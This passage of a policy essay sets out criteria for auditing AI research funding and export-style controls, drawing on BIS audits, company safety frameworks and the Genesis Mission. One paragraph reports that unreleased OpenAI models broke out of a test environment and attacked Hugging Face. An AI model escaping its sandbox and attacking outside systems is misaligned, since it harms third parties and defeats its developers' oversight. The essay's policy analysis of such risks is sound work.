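BIS did not choose its targets systematically either. Eight specialists decided which shipments to check, mostly by searching millions of shipping records by hand. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years. None of them carried out a risk assessment, and most did not know of or use the bureau's own guide to choosing targets. Of the 157 checks the auditors examined closely, 111 lacked supporting records in the official system. For seven of these, staff could not find any documents, not even the inspector's trip report. The inspector general had already criticized inconsistent selection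 in 2020, and BIS had responded with guides that explained only how to enter data.

BIS replied that almost 20% of the checks had ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating, which it took as proof that the checks work. This suggests that the specialists were choosing suspicious targets. But in 94 of those 132 cases the officer could not establish what had happened, and the auditors concluded that BIS had no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance. A better excuse was that BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad, in ten locations. It also reports that penalties for export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which is a real change, although penalties reflect only the violations that somebody caught.

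Review by several agencies also has problems. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that officials from Defense, Energy and State said BIS had removed license conditions without consulting them. Defense named seven licenses whose conditions the agencies had already agreed on through the dispute process. It discovered the changes by accident while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven, saying that some repeated promises the exporter had already made and others did not apply to the sale. BIS's reasons may have been good, but the agencies that had asked for the conditions had no chance to dispute them.

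GAO also found that the reviewers could not easily get the information they needed. BIS writes reports on the reliability of foreign buyers, but it keeps them on a separate classified website that few people at the other agencies can open. Energy officials sometimes did not know that a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying a license just to start the dispute process, because BIS would then share more information. ACDA had a similar problem with the Defense Department in the 1970s. Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still lists them all as open and reports that Commerce said in December 2025 that it planned no further response.

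Better procedures cannot help if senior officials do not want violations found. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported allegations that Commerce leaders had held back investigations into smuggled AI chips and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. If the allegations are true, they show that a program's auditor should not report to an official who wants the program to grow.

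### Using the method on AI programs

Most of these failures are in staffing, record-keeping and follow-up rather than in the questions officials ask. Those questions would improve on cost thresholds and the biology policy because they cover the recipient. The same model could pose a modest risk if a hospital holds it and a serious one if anyone can download it.

Export licensing also gives other agencies more power than ACDA had, since they can appeal as far as the president. A funding agency could adopt this procedure for its riskiest AI grants, but it should probably drop the rule that silence means consent, because under that rule an overworked reviewer would approve grants by doing nothing. It could also easily add the European requirement to explain an approval that follows someone else's refusal.

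Conditions are useful only if someone can check them. An inspector can check a condition such as "Only the 12 people named in this agreement may log in," but "The recipient will use the model responsibly" is too vague to check. Given GAO's findings, it would also be sensible to keep all the conditions in a record that every reviewing agency can see, and to let nobody delete one without the consent of the agency that asked for it. When the agency makes the award, it should set aside money for inspections and require a minimum number of them, to avoid the problems BIS has had without these commitments.

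Under a similar catch-all rule for grants, a project would go to review if the grantee or a program officer knew, or had reason to know, that it would contribute materially to a dangerous capability, even if its subject was on no list. The ban on self-blinding would prevent a team that suspected its model was good at cyberattack from avoiding review by deciding not to test it.

### Where the method fails

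An officer who visits a factory can tell if a machine tool has been sold to someone else, because it will be gone. An officer checking on an AI model would find nothing wrong if someone had copied it, since the original would still be there.

*Published*, a section of the federal regulations in the eCFR, generally excludes unclassified software from export control once someone has posted it on the open internet. A developer who sells a model to one foreign buyer may therefore face more questions than one who posts it online for everyone.

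Most publicly funded science is also exempt from export controls. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes research results that scientists intend to publish and are free to publish. If a funding agency imposes a specific national security control on a grant, such as a right to review papers and withhold permission to publish, the exemption applies only once the researchers have satisfied that control. A general reminder that export laws exist does not limit the exemption. The government therefore already has a legal way to bring a risky project under export control, but someone at the funding agency has to decide to use it.

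A general-purpose model also has no single end use. Officials can sometimes avoid this problem by exempting a narrow use. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a license requirement for chips going to foreign data centers that rent out large amounts of computing to companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online. The distinction is reasonable, but a data center can run a recommender system one month and train a general-purpose model on the same chips the next. If the product is a general-purpose model, an honest applicant would have to describe its end use as almost anything, so the reviewer would learn more by testing what the model can do.

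Export control is also directed at foreign buyers and has little to do with the government's own programs. For example, under the 2024 version of the catch-all rules, Americans needed a license to support military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and several other countries, but federal employees and contractors did not if they were carrying out a lawful program "subject to control by the President by other means". The exemption makes some sense, since a government gains little by applying to itself for a license. But nobody has yet set up those "other means" for AI grants and purchases.

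### A grant of computing time

Suppose a university team asks a federal agency for one million chip-hours on a government supercomputer to train an AI agent that finds and repairs flaws in widely used open-source software. A small security company will help, and the team plans to post the finished model online. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the grant comes to about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Nothing leaves the country, so BIS would not ordinarily review the grant.

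BIS teaches exporters to first ask whether the customer is on a government list, whether the transaction makes sense, and whether there are any red flags. This team would probably pass all three checks. An auditor would find more by asking the more detailed questions from the catch-all rules.

| Question for an export | Same question for the grant | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the item suit the stated use? | Does this project need a million chip-hours? | Similar training runs give a rough figure; a far larger request would be a red flag |
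| Does the use suit the buyer? | Has the team worked on software security? | Its publications should show this |
| Who are the parties? | Who can log in, and who gets the model? | The team and the company at first, then anyone |
| How much would the item contribute to a weapon? | How much better at attack would this model be than models already available? | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Has the buyer diverted goods before? | Has the team used earlier grants for unapproved work? | The computing center's records may show this |
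| What assurances has the buyer given? | What will the team promise, and can the agency check it? | Nothing yet |

The team looks trustworthy, so the main concern is its plan to post the model. That would make it available to the programmers who maintain the software, but also to anyone who wants to attack that software. Refusing the grant would deprive the maintainers of a useful tool, and a better-funded developer might build something similar anyway.

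The agency could approve the grant on four conditions. Only named people may log in. The team must test the model for cyberattack ability at agreed points during training. The maintainers must get the model first, for perhaps 90 days, to repair what it finds. The team may post the model only if it gives attackers no substantial help beyond what public models already offer. An inspector could check each condition against login records, test results and dates. Checking the last condition would also require an agreed measure of "substantial help".

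Computing time is easier to supervise than exported goods because the machine never leaves the government's building. The operator can see who is using it and for how many hours, and can cut off access the same day. The agency could therefore check these facts for every grant without sending anyone abroad. But usage records would not show what the model had learned to do, and the operator cannot control a copy once the team has downloaded it. Downloading the model is equivalent to shipping a good, so the agency should see the test results before allowing it.

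## What criteria follow, and how should rivals be counted?

An official who checked only whether the university team was trustworthy would have approved the grant of computing time. One who checked only whether the model could help attackers might have refused it. The four conditions are a better answer than either, and they depend on several facts at once. The older systems of review and the evidence on acceleration suggest five criteria that an auditor could score for any program:

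- Capability link is whether the program helps to produce a named dangerous capability. The 2026 biology policy defines dangerous work by its outcome in much the same way.
- Acceleration is how much sooner that capability arrives because of the program. It replaces the cost thresholds that let cheap but dangerous weapons programs escape the arms control statements.
- Recipient and diversion covers who gets the output, and whether it could pass to others or to another use. Export officials already ask this.
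- Safeguard conditions are the security, testing or reporting that the program requires in return for its support. The models are export license conditions and the risk plans in biology.
- Protective benefit is the risk that the program reduces, through defense, safety work or its effect on rivals. Congress asked about benefits in the arms control statements and the early ones offered little else, so this criterion needs the most evidence.

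A high score is bad news for capability link, acceleration and diversion, and good news for safeguards and protective benefit.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability link | No named capability appears in the aims or likely results | The output is general (methods, chips, data) and would improve a named capability along with many harmless ones | A named capability is an aim, or specialists see a substantial risk of one |
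| Acceleration | Less than a day for each year of the program | A day to a month | More than a month |
| Recipient and diversion | Named users work on a system that the agency can shut off | Vetted organizations hold their own copies | Anyone can copy the output, or nobody has checked the recipient |
| Safeguard conditions | None, or a general promise | Specific written conditions, but no money to check them | Specific conditions, money to check them, and the power to stop the work |
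| Protective benefit | A claim without a measurement | A measured benefit that reaches defenders and attackers together | A measured benefit that reaches defenders first, or that comes with little gain in general capability |

The precedents support the proposed criteria better than they support any particular cutoff. The biology policy never defined "substantial risk", so an AI version should. A reasonable starting cutoff would be one chance in ten, as judged by specialists who do not work for the sponsor. On the rough estimate of time gained, a $293 million research call scores low on acceleration and all federal AI research outside defense scores medium. Auditors should score closely related awards together, because a sponsor could otherwise split a program until every piece scored low.

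### From scores to a decision

| Capability link | Other scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | No action |
| Medium | Acceleration low | No action |
| Medium | Acceleration medium or high | Added conditions |
| High | Neither acceleration nor diversion high | Added conditions |
| High | Acceleration or diversion high, protective benefit medium or high | Redesign |
| High | Acceleration or diversion high, protective benefit low | Halt |

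"Added conditions" means the agency raises the safeguards to high before it pays. A program that already has high safeguards can go ahead, and a recipient who refuses them gets no support.

"Redesign" means changing the program itself, such as who gets its output or how its money is split between capability and protection. The auditor then scores the new version. If neither acceleration nor diversion can be reduced, the agency should proceed only when safeguards and protective benefit are both high and an official above the agency signs the decision.

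"Halt" means the agency stops paying, or withholds its license or permit, until the facts change. It doesn't prevent anyone from doing the same work with private money.

Most AI research is general, and most single grants gain a few hours at most. Without the second row of the table, the rule would put conditions on nearly every AI laboratory in the country, much as the biology rules froze work on tuberculosis. The drawback of including that row is that the rule will sometimes let through a small grant for a general method that turns out to be as important as the Transformer.

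Under this rule, the grant of computing time is sent back for redesign. It scores high on capability link because the project aims to find software flaws, and high on diversion because the model would be posted. The benefit is medium because maintainers and attackers would get the model on the same day. The four conditions would lower the diversion score and raise the benefit. If inspections were also in place, the revised grant could go ahead.

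Some scores will be guesses. For these, the auditor can try both plausible levels and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the auditor has no reason to spend more time on the score.

An agency should score a program before requesting money for it, while the design is still easy to change, and again before making an award. It should score the program a third time just before the output leaves its control, or as soon as a test gives a worrying result. It should also rescore multi-year purchases and subsidies every year.

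### Which capabilities to name

AI companies have already listed dangerous capabilities in more detail than most laws do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a "Critical" one creates an unprecedented route. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

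Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the few specialists who could design new ones;
- being trusted and capable enough to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- automating research, above all AI research.

An auditor could adopt these lists almost unchanged. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such company frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

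Two details of OpenAI's criteria need adjusting. OpenAI sets its bar for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 people or $1 billion in SB 53. It also measures how much a model helps would-be weapon makers compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is a fair way to decide whether a capability is dangerous, but to decide whether a program adds to the danger, the auditor should compare the program's output with the models people can already use today.

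It can be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company had to explain how the threshold worked. Another view in the same article was that the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Two weeks later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which had taken no part in the attack.

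The framework requires a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework. The threshold therefore changed the company's behavior within days, but a company that writes its own rule can also rewrite it as soon as the rule becomes burdensome. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development, and all eight policies have this weakness.

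Thresholds for automated AI research are harder still. One of OpenAI's Critical tests is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before this test is met. Anthropic's test is whether the pace of progress doubles, plausibly in substantial part because of automation.

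Experts were unsure whether even the lower threshold had been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by July 15, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward "not crossed". On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models.

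Anthropic was right to count expectations, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old. A program auditor should also score a capability link as high when specialists expect a threshold to be crossed, without waiting for the developer to confirm it. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches its thresholds.

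### Does safety money buy safety?

Much publicly funded AI work is labelled "safety", and an auditor cannot assume the label is accurate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They used principal component analysis to reduce the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, to one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

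A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.

| Safety benchmark | A better score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
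| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as one's accuracy warrants | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own views | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

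Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A research team could therefore report a big improvement in "truthfulness" when it had only built a more capable model. "Safetywashing", the word in their title, means presenting capability gains as safety gains. They say one cause is that researchers want to appeal to grantmakers. An agency that rewarded protective benefit without measuring it would give researchers another reason to safetywash.

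General-purpose work scores medium rather than low on capability link because of the WMDP result. As models improved in general, they also learned more that could help someone build a weapon, whether or not anyone wanted them to.

The study compares different models, so it can't show how a particular safety technique affects a single model. Some measures that are useless for comparing models work well for comparing techniques on the same model. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The study leaves out interpretability because it had no established benchmarks, though it is one of the fields where public money probably adds most. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may be quite different for 2026 models.

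The agency can fairly easily ask a grantee to apply the safety method to one fixed model and report the change in both safety and general capability. If resistance to jailbreaks rises sharply and capability barely moves, the safety benefit is probably real. If both rise together, the work should score medium, though it may still be worth funding because companies readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products.

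### Funding protection first

Differential technology development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002. It suits a funding agency because the agency can change the order by moving money, without forbidding anything. Similarly, if automated AI research passes a danger threshold, the Institute for Progress (IFP) would encourage companies to shift chips and staff from the riskiest work to safety research, defenses, or spreading the benefits of existing models.

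An auditor can estimate how much sooner a program brings defenses as well as dangers. If a program brings an attack capability forward by two weeks and the matching defense by eight, defenders gain six weeks. But a defense helps only once people have installed it, so the relevant date is when hospitals and power companies have repaired their software, which may be long after a laboratory shows the repair works.

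Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about a related strategy, defensive acceleration, which relies on heavy investment in defensive technology. Some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against, which is a good reason to demand more evidence in some fields than in others. A tool that finds software flaws can protect people within weeks if the maintainers get it first, but a tool that designs viruses could help someone make a weapon long before anyone had tested and manufactured a vaccine. An agency should therefore be slow to give a biological design tool a high score for protective benefit just because it might help vaccine makers.

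### The case for staying ahead

When a government slows its own programs, it does not slow those of its rivals. If a rival with weaker safeguards then reaches a dangerous capability first, the total risk may be higher than if the government had not slowed down. On this argument, a government can make the world safer by accelerating its programs, and an audit that counts only the home country's contribution to the risk will recommend halting programs that reduce the total risk.

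According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 version dropped this unconditional promise because, Anthropic argues, if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". IFP applies the same reasoning to countries and wants the United States to extend its lead, which would give it more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research.

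The argument is a serious one, but it depends on several assumptions, and an auditor can check most of them.

The rival has to be close in capability. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly released closed models, which are American. Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models in general were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the gap depends on the capability. Both figures compare released models, and the true gap may be wider. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures catch up. Chinese laboratories may also be holding models back.

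A three-month gap is small enough for the argument to apply, but large compared with what most programs can change. A research call that gains 12 hours adds about half a percent to a three-month lead. An agency can't reasonably claim both that its program is too small to affect the danger and that it is vital to the race.

Someone also has to use the lead to improve safety. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it is about to have a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. This is a useful example for a public program, but Anthropic's competitors include other American companies, so a national lead of three months over China would not trigger the promise.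 A country can use its lead for safety only if its top companies slow down together, and pausing releases isn't enough if training continues.

The work must not leak to rivals. Publicly funded research usually fails this test as soon as researchers publish it. Closed models leak more slowly, but a rival can still train its own model on their answers, a technique called distillation, or steal them outright. IFP's plan for extending the American lead includes measures against both, which would be unnecessary if the lead were secure.

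Finally, the rival must not speed up in response. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) warns that other countries may see AI adoption by the US government as a threat and accelerate their own, and that government demand would probably draw more investment into AI. But it argues that a government without good AI tools will be too slow to handle an AI crisis, so adoption can also reduce risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintains that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Neither essay measures how strongly rivals react, which is probably the least certain part of the calculation.

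### How the assumptions change the verdict

A small calculation shows how much depends on them. Suppose a program brings a dangerous capability forward by one month in the leading country. Everyone loses a month of ordinary preparation. In return, the leader gets up to one extra month before the rival arrives, which it can spend on safety. The net change is:

**net months of safety work = w × s × (1 − r) − 1**

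- w is the value of a month of safety work with the finished system in hand, compared with an ordinary month beforehand.
- s is the share of the extra lead that the leader really spends on safety.
- r is the share of the speedup that the rival matches, through copying, theft or its own response.

If w is 1, the program can at best break even. The argument from rivalry therefore holds only if late safety work is worth more than early work. That is plausible, since by then researchers can study the real system and use it as a research assistant. The table uses a w of 3, which is a generous guess.

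| Share of lead spent on safety (s) | Share of speedup the rival matches (r) | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | +2 months |
| Half | None | +0.5 months |
| Half | Half | −0.25 months |
| A quarter | None | −0.25 months |
| Any | All, for example because the work is published | −1 month |

The same program gains two months of safety work in the first row and loses one month in the last. The results differ only because of how the leader uses the time and what the rival obtains, since the program's technology is the same in both rows.

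The calculation assumes that the leader needs more time than it has, which is probably true with a three-month lead. If the lead were several years, another month would add almost nothing, and the program would just take away a month of preparation. The result would also change if the rival were already ahead, because speeding up the follower doesn't bring the first dangerous system forward unless the rival reacts.

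It also leaves out who ends up with the power. Winning a race does not remove the danger of authoritarian rule, though someone who shares Amodei's fear of authoritarian states might accept a loss of safety time to keep a democracy in front. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project to build advanced AI as high-risk for war, for loss of control and for a lasting authoritarian regime, the last because the winners could abuse their position. Of their four risks, they rate only misuse by malicious or careless people as low, since a central project could keep the technology away from them.

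### What a rival should count for

Rivalry belongs under protective benefit, and it should raise that score by one level at most. To claim the extra level, the sponsor would have to put four things in writing:

- recent evidence of the gap, for the capability in question;
- a commitment that says who will slow down, and at what point, to use the lead for safety;
- an explanation of why the output will not reach the rival;
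- an estimate of how the rival will respond.

A sponsor who can't supply all four gets no credit. With the credit, a program that would otherwise face a halt could be redesigned instead. It would still need every safeguard. A sponsor who believes in the race should want those safeguards, because a stolen model helps the rival most.

Companies already make this kind of exception harder to approve. When Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that others pose the same risk anyway, its chief executive can approve the risk report only with the explicit consent of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had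 really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. A government could require the same public admission whenever it relaxes a rule because of a rival.

Governments can also lengthen a lead without speeding up AI development. Better security at AI companies lowers r without reducing preparation time. Withholding chips from a rival may do the same, though foreign chipmakers might supply the rival instead. IFP's plan combines such measures with more electricity and faster data center construction, which also speed up the leader. An auditor should score the two groups separately, because rivalry is a much stronger reason to protect a lead than to speed up.

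## How does research funding fare under the criteria?

The Genesis Mission, a federal program led by the Energy Department, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. President Trump launched it in November 2025. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares it to the Manhattan Project and calls for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". The mission is hard to score because it consists of several hundred projects, on subjects from fusion reactors to RNA, that share computers, data and software.

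The AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is much simpler. Its one goal was to find and repair software flaws automatically, and DARPA published the results.

### The mission's money and partners

The executive order provided no funding. The department announced the first $320 million in December 2025, mostly for national laboratories. According to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), $40 million of this went to the American Science Cloud, which hosts data and models, and $30 million to the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which builds software for the other teams. Some of the awards came from programs that had opened in 2024, so not all of the work can be attributed to the mission.

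A $293 million call for proposals followed. The Department of Energy's March 2026 presentation describes awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and $6 million to $15 million for three years. In July the department chose 278 projects. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of them, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest is a $60 million project on nuclear power.

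| Source of support | Amount |
|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million |
| Call for proposals, 2026 | $293 million |
| Commitments from partners by July 2026 | More than $800 million |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million in fiscal year 2026, over $1.3 billion in 2027 |
| All federal agencies | More than $5 billion |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would double-count. Sources also disagree about what the $5 billion in the last row covers. Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, presents it as the budget for the 278 awards, but E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* and Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* describe it as a commitment by several agencies. The second reading fits much better with a $293 million call.

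The partners include most of the leading American AI developers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with chipmakers and cloud companies. The partners' agreements are memorandums of understanding. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the later $800 million includes computing, cloud credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding.

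Here the companies are supporting the government rather than being subsidized by it, so an auditor should find out what they get in return. They could be getting publicity, future customers, or something that improves their next models, such as unpublished data or scientists' corrections to a model's reasoning. The department has published the names of its partners but not the terms of each deal.

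### What the self-improvement team does

The March presentation lists "AI Self Improvement" as one of ModCon's teams, beside "Safety and Security". Congress used similar language in a $150 million appropriation that includes early work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering, according to a summary in ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*. To readers of AI companies' safety policies, these phrases sound like the automation of AI research, one of the most dangerous AI capabilities.

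The team's actual work is much more modest. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), a set of slides from April, describes a team called "Self-Improving Models", which is almost certainly the same one because the rest of the team list matches. Its software, APEIRON, keeps a scientific model up to date in four steps:

1. It monitors the model's predictions as new experimental data arrive.
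2. It detects drift, which means that the predictions no longer match the measurements.
3. It retrains the model on the new data.
4. It goes on monitoring the retrained model.

For example, SLAC (2026), a national accelerator laboratory in California, tried APEIRON on old data from its X-ray laser. The laser's behavior changes over time, so a model of it becomes less accurate. Retraining that model doesn't help anyone design a better learning algorithm or a more capable general-purpose model. On this evidence, the team scores low on the capability link criterion.

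The ModCon team's agent framework is meant to coordinate thousands of AI agents at once on the department's supercomputers. In one test, 2,048 nodes of the Aurora supercomputer processed 1.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 35 minutes. The framework scores medium on capability link because its output is general: software that runs thousands of agents on physics problems could probably run them on AI research too. It scores low on acceleration because the test used Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, and AI companies already run large teams of much better agents.

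The department has since started calling AI "Super Intelligence" in its announcements. An auditor who relied on names would have to raise every project's score in the portfolio, including the fusion simulations.

### Biology and the open models

The mission's biology work comes closest to a named dangerous capability. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes a team that uses AI to work out what proteins do, in support of synthetic biology. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists two relevant projects among 12 larger awards worth $159 million. One will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size for training AI models. The other will build tools for designing enzymes.

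The stated purposes are hardier crops, useful microbes and working enzymes, and there is no sign that anyone involved wants a weapon. Specialists would need to judge whether better RNA and enzyme models would also help someone who did. The 2026 biology policy exempts most purely computational work, so these teams could probably train their models without anyone having to make that judgment.

The budget is a weak guide to acceleration here. An average award in this group is about $4.4 million a year. If the whole world spent $50 million a year on the same narrow problem, which is only a guess, the formula for time gained would give about 16 days per year, a medium score. But the project's main product is data, and a database five times as large could easily have a bigger effect than its cost suggests.

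Recipients are a bigger concern for the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the department launched in August 2026. Its models will be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. The Department of Energy (2026) lists biology among the fields they should serve. The first will be Genesis-Science-1, an agent for scientific computing. Its developer, Arcee AI, says it will find the computing power and train, evaluate and release the model, while national laboratories supply scientific material and check the results.

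Under this division of labor, an audit would be most useful before the laboratories hand over their material. After that, the department has much less control over what happens to the model, so it would need to settle the tests and the conditions for release beforehand.

The Department of Energy lists five gates for contributed data: scientific fit, rights and handling, expert and evaluation readiness, technical integration, and final selection. Misuse could come up under "handling" or at final selection, but neither description mentions it. The department promises that people will approve decisions about safety, security and publication, and that the model won't get blanket access to the department's systems. The promise of human approval would be stronger if it named a test that the model has to pass.

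### Has anyone reviewed the mission's risks?

There appears to be no published risk review of the mission. The executive order requires a yearly report to the president on six topics, which include the state of the platform, scientific results and partnerships, but not risk. In December 2025 the mission's director, Darío Gil, gave Congress his measures of success: computing capacity, the size and quality of data sets, the models' ability to solve problems, and how many scientists use them. The mission could do well on all of these and still produce a dangerous model. The department may have done an internal or classified review, which would be normal for an agency that runs nuclear weapons laboratories.

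The mission does have safeguards. The order requires strict vetting of the platform's users, cybersecurity standards and compliance with export controls. ModCon's safety team had eight members in April, compared with nine on the self-improvement team. The safety team is building agents that attack a model to find its weaknesses, estimate how uncertain its answers are, and help explain those answers. ModCon also gives each model a "card" with a place for safety considerations.

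Most of this protects the platform from intruders and scientists from wrong answers. An enzyme model could be secure, accurate and well documented and still help someone develop a weapon. The department knows how to test for this risk. When it asked for outside advice on an earlier AI initiative in 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) suggested ways to approach the department's "ongoing" tests of whether AI models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The mission's public announcements don't make such a test a condition of an award.

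### Scores for the mission

Scoring the mission's parts separately is more useful than giving the whole mission one score, which would mean very little. If agencies spent the $5 billion evenly over four years, the formula would give about two days of general AI progress per year, or half a day if total AI investment is now $500 billion. Most of the money also goes to applying AI rather than improving it.

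| Part of the mission | Capability link | Acceleration | Recipient and diversion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement team | Low | Not needed | Not needed | No action |
| Agent framework on the shared platform | Medium | Low | Low | No action |
| RNA and enzyme design | Medium or high | Medium | High if the teams publish their models | Added conditions, or halt |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Medium | Low | High | No action |
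| Defense Department's biosecurity computing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None possible |

Evidence supports the first row and the diversion scores for the platform and Genesis-Science-1. The acceleration scores and the capability link for biology are judgments supported by rough arithmetic. For biology, that judgment determines whether the work continues. The rule would halt the work if specialists saw more than a one-in-ten chance that it would produce a dangerous capability, because its protective benefit is so far only a claim. If they saw a smaller chance, the agency would add conditions and let the work continue. A few days of expert review could settle this for each project.

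The last row refers to the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing project with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Skinner reports that its budget will grow from $30 million to $150 million in a year. The project might be the most protective part of the mission or the most dangerous, and the public description is too short to tell which. It could be dangerous because defenders against biological weapons often have to study how those weapons work.

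The mission rates low on protective benefit, mainly because nobody has measured it. Promising candidates include work on detecting biological threats early, in the National Institutes of Health's share, and cybersecurity for scientific AI, a topic in the March call. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) suggests that agencies move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance, which would be $15 million to $29 million of the $293 million call.

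Gil also argued from rivalry, telling Congress that an adversary who adopted these methods first would be "1,000x better". This earns the mission no credit under the criteria because he offered no evidence of the gap and no plan to use a lead for safety. A rival could also download the open-weight models.

Additionality is the one criterion on which the mission could produce unusually good evidence. E&E News reports more than 5,000 applications for the 278 places. If the department kept the reviewers' scores, economists could repeat Howell's study of small-business grants on these teams to find out how much of the work would have happened anyway. The study wouldn't show where the money came from. Scientific American reports that the $5 billion will come from existing agencies while total federal science funding is set to fall, and Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research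 funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Money taken from other sciences would all be new funding for AI research, while money relabeled from older AI programs would add nothing.

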